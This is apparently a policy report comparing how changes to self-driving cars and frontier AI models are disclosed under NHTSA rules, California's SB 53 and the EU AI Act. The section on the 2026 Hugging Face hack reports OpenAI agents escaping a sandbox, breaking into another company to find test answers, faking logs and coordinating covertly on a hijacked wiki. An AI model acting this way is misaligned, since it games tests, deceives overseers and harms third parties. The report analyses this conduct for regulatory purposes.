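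Most fields on the crash-report form are public, but other filings can be redacted more heavily. NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about whether its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, meets federal safety standards. According to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information.

### What recall filings add

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. The notice, which NHTSA publishes, describes the defect, the remedy and the number of vehicles affected, and gives a chronology of the events that led to the decision. The duty applies even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update, which requires no visit to a garage.

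In May 2025 Waymo filed recall 25E-034, which covered 1,212 vehicles whose software could fail to avoid chains, gates and similar barriers. The company knew of 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused an injury. The filing identifies the faulty software as fifth-generation releases from before 7 November 2024. Waymo had already updated its fleet when it filed. The fix came about two years after the earliest collisions and about six months before the recall.

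The recall filing is far more useful than a crash report for tracking changes, because it identifies the fault and gives a date that separates the old software from the new. The label "5th Generation ADS" doesn't distinguish them, since it applied to Waymo's cars both before and after the fix. An outsider can learn from the filing that the new release was less likely to hit a gate, but not whether Waymo retrained a model, added a rule or adjusted how the car interprets its sensors.

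The delay between a fix and its recall varies. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, finished on 12 January 2024 and filed the recall in February. The filing deadline runs from when the company decides that a defect exists, so a recall that follows the fix is not necessarily late. But the public may learn of a change only after it has reached every car.

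Tesla's recall 23V-838, of December 2023, covered just over two million cars. According to the filing, the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla's remedy was to make the warnings more prominent, add checks when drivers switched Autosteer on or used it away from highways, and suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The filing lists the update as release 2023.44.30, which cars would begin to receive on or shortly after 12 December. NHTSA had begun its investigation in August 2021, after eleven crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles. The earliest was in January 2018, almost six years before the update.

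Tesla's filing shows fairly clearly whether there was a change, when it was made, and which part it affected, but not whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had, citing crashes in updated cars and the results of the agency's own tests. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Two cars with release 2023.44.30 could therefore behave differently, and even a complete record of version numbers would not show which settings a driver had chosen.

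The main limitation of recalls is that they leave out software changes that don't fix a defect. A company that rewrites its driving software to make the ride smoother, or to handle a new city, has no defect to report, so it files no recall. If that rewrite makes the car worse at detecting cyclists, the first public sign may be a crash report with the software version redacted.

### Why a drop in crashes doesn't show that an update worked

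Counting crash reports before and after the update date given in a recall filing can't show how the update affected crash risk. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so the counts lack a denominator, as do adverse-event reports for medical devices. Mileage alone would not solve the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a company's cars have 2 crashes per million miles on highways and 10 per million miles in cities. The company releases an update that doesn't affect safety. At about the same time, it moves many of its cars from city streets to highways, and the regulator stops requiring reports of minor bumps.

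| Invented figures | Six months before the update | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 5 million | 8 million |
| City miles | 5 million | 2 million |
| Highway crashes | 10 | 16 |
| City crashes | 50 | 20 |
| All crashes | 60 | 36 |
| Minor bumps no longer reportable | 0 | 9 |
| Crashes reported | 60 | 27 |

Reported crashes fall by 55%, both in total and per mile, since the cars drive 10 million miles in each period. The software is no safer on either kind of road. Moving the cars accounts for 24 of the 33 fewer reports, and the new rule accounts for the other nine.

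In June 2025, NHTSA amended its crash-reporting rule to add a damage threshold, partly to filter out cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated vehicle. Waymo had to adjust its crash series for the amendment. Anyone who compares reports from early and late 2025 without a similar adjustment could mistake the effect of the new rule for better driving.

Fleet growth can hide an improvement just as easily. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and reported 14 crashes in roughly eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). By October 2026, the fleet had grown to an estimated 1,000 cars, roughly eighty times its original size, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a petition alleging that the cars speed in school zones. Fleet size is only a rough substitute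 for mileage, because a car that drives all day covers far more miles than one that waits in a depot.

Where people drive also matters in Tesla's driver-assistance figures. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the company, reports that crashes with airbag deployments rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% on other roads, to 414, in January to September 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. City driving grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's safety reports of November 2025 and October 2026.

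The shift towards cities can't explain the whole increase, since highway crashes also more than doubled. More driving must explain some of it, but Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. That would be worrying, but it isn't enough to blame an update. The crash figures cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, while the mileage shares cover only FSD. Because the version field is redacted, outsiders also can't compare cars on one release with cars on another.

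As with medical devices, the share of incidents that companies report can change too. Some cars send their manufacturer detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while others send very little, so an update that improved a car's crash recording could raise the number of reports without any increase in crashes. Crashes also tend to fall after a fix whether or not it worked, because companies often release fixes after an unusual cluster of incidents, and quieter periods tend to follow such clusters anyway. The two Waymo collisions in Phoenix involved the same truck, which was being towed in an unusual way, so a few months without another such collision would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

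A fairer test would compare crashes per mile for the old and new software on the same kinds of road and under the same reporting rules, preferably while both versions were in use. Companies could do this when they release an update to part of the fleet first. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the mileage for each software version. Waymo publishes its mileage and benchmarks adjusted for where its cars drive. Outsiders can use these to track its overall safety record over time, but not to isolate the effect of one release.

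Auto Innovators, the carmakers' US trade association, told the government in May 2026 that the crash data were of limited use for analysis because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles. The criticism is correct, but it is also a good reason to collect mileage data.

### What California's reports add

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has supplied some of the missing mileage data. It has long required companies with permits to test automated vehicles to report collisions within ten days, and to report miles driven and disengagements (when the system or a human ends automated driving) each year. These reports cover testing, not customers' ordinary use of Level 2 systems, so they do little to explain Tesla's FSD figures. Disengagements are also a poor measure of improvement, since a cautious safety driver will take over more often than a relaxed one using the same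 software. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with more frequent reports on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. A state law passed in 2024 adds a record of traffic violations by allowing police, from July 2026, to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car without a human driver breaks a traffic law.

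## California's frontier AI law: published reports and confidential ones

California also regulates the companies that build the largest AI models, under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish their safety rules and a report on each new model, but reports of serious incidents go confidentially to a state agency. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and a state official said the incident fell below the threshold for even a confidential report.

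### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so updates can push a model over the threshold. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

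The law doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used, so outsiders can't easily check whether it covers a particular model. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine coverage every year, and must consider whether people outside the company could verify who meets them.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without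 meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This gives outsiders a record of changes to the company's safety rules, although new rules can apply for a month before they are published. The law doesn't require the company to mark the altered passages or keep the old version online, so researchers need to save their own copies.

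The second public document is the transparency report, which all frontier developers must publish when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could use different criteria and both comply. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

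This gives developers more discretion than medical device makers have. A device maker also makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a new submission, but it applies the FDA's test, whereas a large frontier developer writes its own. For example, OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" four times between May and October 2026. If that model is large enough for the law to cover, OpenAI's own criteria determine whether any of those updates needed a report. The law also doesn't specify whether a change to the system layer, such as a weaker safety filter, can count as a modification of the model.

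Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader of a redacted framework should therefore learn more about what was removed than a reader of Tesla's crash reports, where the redaction shows only that the company asked for confidentiality.

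### What a transparency report shows about a change

The law lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report. The contents it requires vary a good deal in how much they help someone compare a model with its predecessor:

| Required content | What a comparison with the previous report could show |
|---|---|
| Release date | When the new model replaced or joined the old one |
| Languages and types of output | Added or dropped abilities, such as producing images |
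| Intended uses and restrictions | Changes in what the developer permits |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and their results (large developers only) | A higher or lower risk rating, if the developer used comparable tests |
| Involvement of outside evaluators (large developers only) | Whether outsiders took part in testing both models |
| Other steps under the framework (large developers only) | Safeguards that the developer added or dropped |
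| Website and a way to contact the developer | Nothing about the model |

The list doesn't include a snapshot identifier, the name of the previous model or an account of what the developer changed. Without an identifier, a reader may struggle to match the report to the model in use.

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, illustrates this. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. This rating is the most useful item for tracing a change, because it means OpenAI had rated every earlier model lower. In the card, OpenAI also reports that the model did not show long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. That finding is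 harder to compare across models because it rests on substitute tests and the judgment of OpenAI's own experts, and the company admits it has no definitive test.

OpenAI's benchmark results provide a third comparison, in which the model scores much higher on coding than OpenAI's earlier models. Together these items show that the model changed, roughly when it changed, and some of the effects. They don't show whether the gains came from new training data, more post-training or something else, and the law doesn't require OpenAI to explain that.

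### What goes only to the state

Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
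- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law requires the state's form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the form to include the model's name or version, although a developer might put them in the description.

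Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. These models can be more capable than any on sale, and the law doesn't require a transparency report for a model until outsiders can use it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit these summaries and incident reports. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

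An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written two and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists legislators' concessions to opponents. Confidential summaries replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

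Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

Starting 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The law requires it to anonymize and aggregate the information and send the report to the Legislature and the governor, but doesn't expressly require publication. Even if the report becomes public, readers probably won't be able to link an incident to a company, let alone to a model version.

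### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. Nolan reports that when a model's cybersecurity risk is high, the framework calls for special safeguards to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

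OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

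The law required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with a justification if the system card materially changed the rule, but not if the card only explained the rule. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but failing to follow the framework is a separate violation without that excuse. In its defence, OpenAI therefore has to argue that its reading of the framework is correct, because sincerely believing it would not be enough.

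Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the office was examining the complaint or had decided not to. The public evidence shows a real dispute about what OpenAI had promised, but it does not establish a breach.

### The Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed, largely from OpenAI's account. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could fetch software from outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one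 with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

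At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is easy to accept for three of the four kinds of incident, because nothing suggests the hack injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind is more difficult because it requires deception but no injury. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, and omits the fourth kind from its list of what developers must report. Agents that fake their logs seem to meet the first part of the definition, but they would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law provides no way to measure. Snow may have been right, but he spoke more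 than two weeks before METR published its findings, and in his reported remarks he doesn't say which condition the hack failed to meet.

Other officials looked to different laws. In a letter of 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack. Mission Local's September account mentions no penalty. It quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

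### How long OpenAI took to disclose other incidents

The Hugging Face hack became public quickly, mainly because its victim noticed. But when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May 2026 and used it as a message board, the public only learned of it three to four months later, from Reuters in early September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks.

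Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already described. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework. This explanation is plausible, because SB 53 sets no standard for incidents below its threshold. It is also convenient for OpenAI, and there isn't enough public evidence to determine whether embarrassment played a part.

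The new framework produced its first six reports on 16 September. A new internal process for raising safety issues accompanied them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Four more reports had followed by 16 October, on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

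OpenAI's "critical" is its own rating, so an event with that rating isn't necessarily a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Even if the law had covered these cases, the 15-day reporting period would have started on the day OpenAI discovered them. A developer that monitors its models poorly can therefore find an incident months late and still report it on time. The attorneys general's letter cites press reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

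OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could examine. It allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report, published on 26 August, is good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but it can't show when OpenAI should have acted.

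Differences in openness between companies also distort the record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases of AI agent misbehavior, includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which probably occurred during real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The collection includes only incidents that a developer chose to describe in enough detail, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often.

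### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The company was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

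The proposed definition would fit the Hugging Face hack well, but it might not cover the takeover of a public wiki if the agents exposed nothing confidential. Widening the definition alone would add little to the public record, because reports to Cal OES would remain exempt from disclosure.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, has proposed that federal rules require developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. California already requires something similar, so the value of a federal rule would depend on whether it defined "substantially" or, like California's law, left the definition to each company. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill that would also set "speed limits" on AI development.

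New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

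### Should incident reports be public?

The best argument for confidentiality is that a useful incident report may also help attackers. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. If the state had published a full description within 15 days, anyone running the same software might have been exposed before a fix was ready. Reports on internal models could also reveal what a company is building and how far along it is.

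Confidentiality may also encourage companies to report more. Two further cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* came from companies that shared them anonymously. That is a very small sample, but it suggests that developers will sometimes describe an incident to outsiders on condition of anonymity.

Another argument is that the state can act on information the public never sees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, called this general approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the idea. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use the evidence to write better laws later. Several contributors have since joined organizations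 with a stake in the outcome, including Cal OES and Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Even so, Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The law's first year suggests that too little information reaches the state. Confidential reports cover only incidents that qualify for reporting, and by Snow's account the Hugging Face hack didn't. Verification is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support this, since the public learned of the two best-known incidents from a victim and a news agency.

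KQED argues for public disclosure, pointing out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it. The summary due in 2027 may not help much, because if it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether developers had none, had only incidents below the threshold, or failed to report some.

California already requires companies to disclose when hackers have stolen certain data, and federal regulators publish individual reports on cars and medical devices. NHTSA publishes crash reports with up to three fields withheld, and the FDA publishes malfunction reports that name the product. Cal OES could similarly release only the developer's name, the model version, the date and the kind of incident, once the developer had fixed the flaw. This would tell an attacker very little, but it would let researchers check whether a later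 version had the same problem. Legislators would first have to change the law, which currently allows only anonymized and aggregated information in the annual report.

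## The EU AI Act: which model changes must be documented, and for whom

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document their models in more detail than California's SB 53 does, and to keep most of that documentation current. But the documents most likely to record a change go to regulators and business customers. The public gets a summary of the training data and, probably from late 2027, entries in a database of high-risk systems.

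### Four records and their readers

The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from AI systems, which are the products companies build with them. A model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *Article 53* requires providers to produce the first three records below. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

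| Record | Who can see it | When the provider must update it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | It must stay up to date |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | It must stay up to date |
| Summary of the content used for training | Everyone | Article 53 sets no such duty; Commission guidance expects updates after training on new data |
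| Database entry for a high-risk system | Everyone, except for some sensitive uses such as policing | It must stay up to date |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of the four. It covers the model's architecture, training, data, computing and energy use, and evaluation results. The AI Office sees it only on request and must then protect any trade secrets in it. A provider could therefore revise it after every update without anyone outside the company seeing the revisions, much as a medical device maker documents a minor change in its own files.

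Companies that build on a model get a shorter document. *Annex XII* of the Act lists the minimum it must contain, including the model's release date, number of parameters, permitted uses, and the type and origin of its training data. The list includes the versions of related software, but not the version of the model or a history of its changes. A customer who saved last year's copy can compare it with the current one, but the Act doesn't expressly require the provider to point out the differences.

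Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must give the system's version and how it relates to previous versions. This documentation isn't public. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, it is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organizations that check whether products comply.

The public database holds much less. A provider has to enter the system's name, its intended purpose, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market or has been recalled. The provider also has to enter a reference that identifies the system, which could be a version number, but the Act doesn't require a list of earlier versions.

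High-risk systems must also be reassessed after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the definition covers changes to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that if a system keeps learning after release, changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This works much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date but doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a revision.

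Providers of open-source models don't have to produce technical documentation for regulators or documentation for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The public loses little information through this exemption, because anyone can download the weights of two open models and compare them directly.

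### Which rules apply now

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the Act did not require OpenAI to document the April 2025 update that made the model excessively flattering.

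*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys and lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

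One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard by that month. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The chapter that creates the public database has applied since August 2026, but companies probably have to register little or nothing until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the Omnibus postponed those rules and the requirements for high-risk systems, but not the database chapter.

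### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. For models with systemic risk, the Code adds a model report, in which the developer describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. This report comes closer to tracking changes than anything in Article 53.

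The developer sends the report to the AI Office when it releases the model, and must update it if something materially undermines the report's argument. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. The last two belong to the system layer, so a developer may have to update the report without having changed the weights. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

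As written, this rule is strong, and its timing is stricter than that of California's 30-day rule for frameworks. The public, however, gets at most a summary of the full report that the AI Office receives. The Code calls for a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it lets the developer remove sensitive material. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change undermines its own argument.

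### How a change in behaviour can fall below a compute threshold

Companies often modify models that other developers have released. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as a new provider only if the modification took more than one third as much computing as training the original model. Even then, the company has to document only the changes it made and the new training data. Researchers want this kind of change record, but few modifications are large enough to require one.

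An example with invented figures shows why. A standard approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, 10²⁵. Suppose the original model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests in a safety test, and three companies each modify it differently.

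| Change | Operations used for training | Share of the original | Dangerous requests refused afterwards | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on 20 trillion tokens of recent news and books | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 94 of 100 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on 50 million tokens of compliant answers | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0001% | 20 of 100 | No |
| A new system prompt | None | 0% | 60 of 100 | No |

Only the first company becomes a provider, although its version behaves almost exactly like the original in the safety test. The second company removed most of the model's refusals with one millionth of the computing used to train the original.

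The Commission chose a high threshold so that small firms could adapt models without taking on a large developer's paperwork. Using computing as the measure has the advantage that a company can calculate it before starting. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says it will still assess cases individually. The threshold doesn't release the original developer from its duties. If OpenAI fine-tunes one of its own models, it has to keep the documentation current however little computing it used. Abraham and Bucknall note that the threshold is mainly about fine-tuning and doesn't address many of the changes companies make around a model.

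### What the training summaries contain so far

The public is entitled to see only one of the three Article 53 documents, the summary of training content. The AI Office has published a template for this summary, in which developers give the size of their data as an approximate range and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content.

In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the European think tank Open Future examined what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about models released after the duty began. None of the three had published anything close to what the template requires. The GPT-5 system card has one sentence on training data, which lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro lists more categories, including licensed data, data from users of Google products and text generated by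 AI. Mistral's documentation mentions training on user input and output from its own products. None of these passages gives the size of a dataset, names a website or states when data collection ended.

These descriptions are nearly useless for comparing versions of a model. The sentence on GPT-5 begins "Like OpenAI's other models", and Open Future found that OpenAI's and Google's descriptions were much like their earlier ones. If a developer doubled the amount of medical text or stopped licensing news archives, the sentence would still be true. At best, a reader might notice that a whole category of data, such as user conversations, had appeared or disappeared.

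Completed templates would be more helpful, since comparing two lists of the largest domains would show which sites had been added or dropped. They would still miss many changes, because a dataset could double in size and stay within the same broad range, and many important updates involve no new websites. DeepSeek's July 2026 change to V4 Flash, for example, involved only post-training.

A missing summary for a new model appears to breach the Act, whereas the rules allow Tesla to redact its crash reports. All three companies had also signed the Code of Practice. But the claim of a breach comes from a campaigning organization that had proposed a stricter template of its own, and no regulator had ruled on it. The review also came almost eight months before the Commission could issue fines, so it can't show how providers behaved once fines were possible.

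Open Future suggests that the companies may have been waiting for a competitor to go first, or may not have wanted to show that they all train on much the same public data. It has no internal evidence for either motive, so this isn't proof of strategic omission. Fear of copyright lawsuits would be another reason to stay vague.

### Which changes deserve disclosure?

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, gives some idea of how many changes a stricter rule might cover. It describes an analysis of 143 updates in five developers' changelogs from October 2023 to January 2025, which classified 61.1% as potentially raising systemic risk and 4.8% as focused on safety and security. The Future Society wants full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities or features or bring a model to new platforms, and lighter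 treatment for minor ones.

That is about 87 risky updates in 16 months, or roughly one per developer per month. But the category is very broad: launching a Gemini app for iPhones would call for a full assessment under this proposal, even if the model behind it were the same. The analysis also relied on changelogs, so it couldn't count silent updates.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

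| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous ability that the model lacked before | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further from the earlier answers than a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety filters, search, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

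In the example above, the fine-tuned model that refused only 20 dangerous requests would set off the capability trigger. The new system prompt would set off the component trigger and probably the capability trigger too, since refusals fell by 35 points. The amount of computing would no longer matter. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so the hardest question, how large a shift is too large, remains open.

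### Would full disclosure bury users in detail?

Ferrario and Hatherley object to reporting every change, but they take the harm from unreported changes seriously. They describe "update opacity", in which a user can't tell why the same input now produces a different output. Their hypothetical example is a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site or transfer them to a specialist centre.

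The hospitals upgrade their scanners, and the developer retrains the model on newer scans. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within the limits of its original assessment, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Part of what the doctors learned over eight months about when to trust the system is now wrong, and they have no time to read a changelog during an emergency.

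Ferrario and Hatherley would have the developer measure the system on several dimensions, such as accuracy and robustness, and collect the results at time *t* in a list *m*(*t*). The developer then discloses an update if

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

where *t*₀ is the date of deployment, *t*ᵢ the date of the update, Δ a measure of the distance between the two lists, and ε the largest change that users can safely ignore. The comparison is always with the system as first deployed. If ε is 3 points and each update shifts the results by 1 point in the same direction, the fourth update requires disclosure. A comparison with the previous version, like the one in Fibresolve's plan, would never require it.

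The rule can only detect changes in what the developer measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy barely changed, so the formula would miss the change unless *m* included recommendations by age group. The developer would have to anticipate which groups matter, or regulators would have to specify them.

When the rule requires disclosure, doctors would see a short notice on the screen where they make the decision, hospital managers would get a summary, and auditors would get a full log. This largely answers the worry that too many notices would distract doctors. A long public log does no harm to people who never open it, and researchers can search it, so the risk of overload is a good reason to limit alerts but a poor one to keep the log of component changes private.

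### Would developers tune their models to the thresholds?

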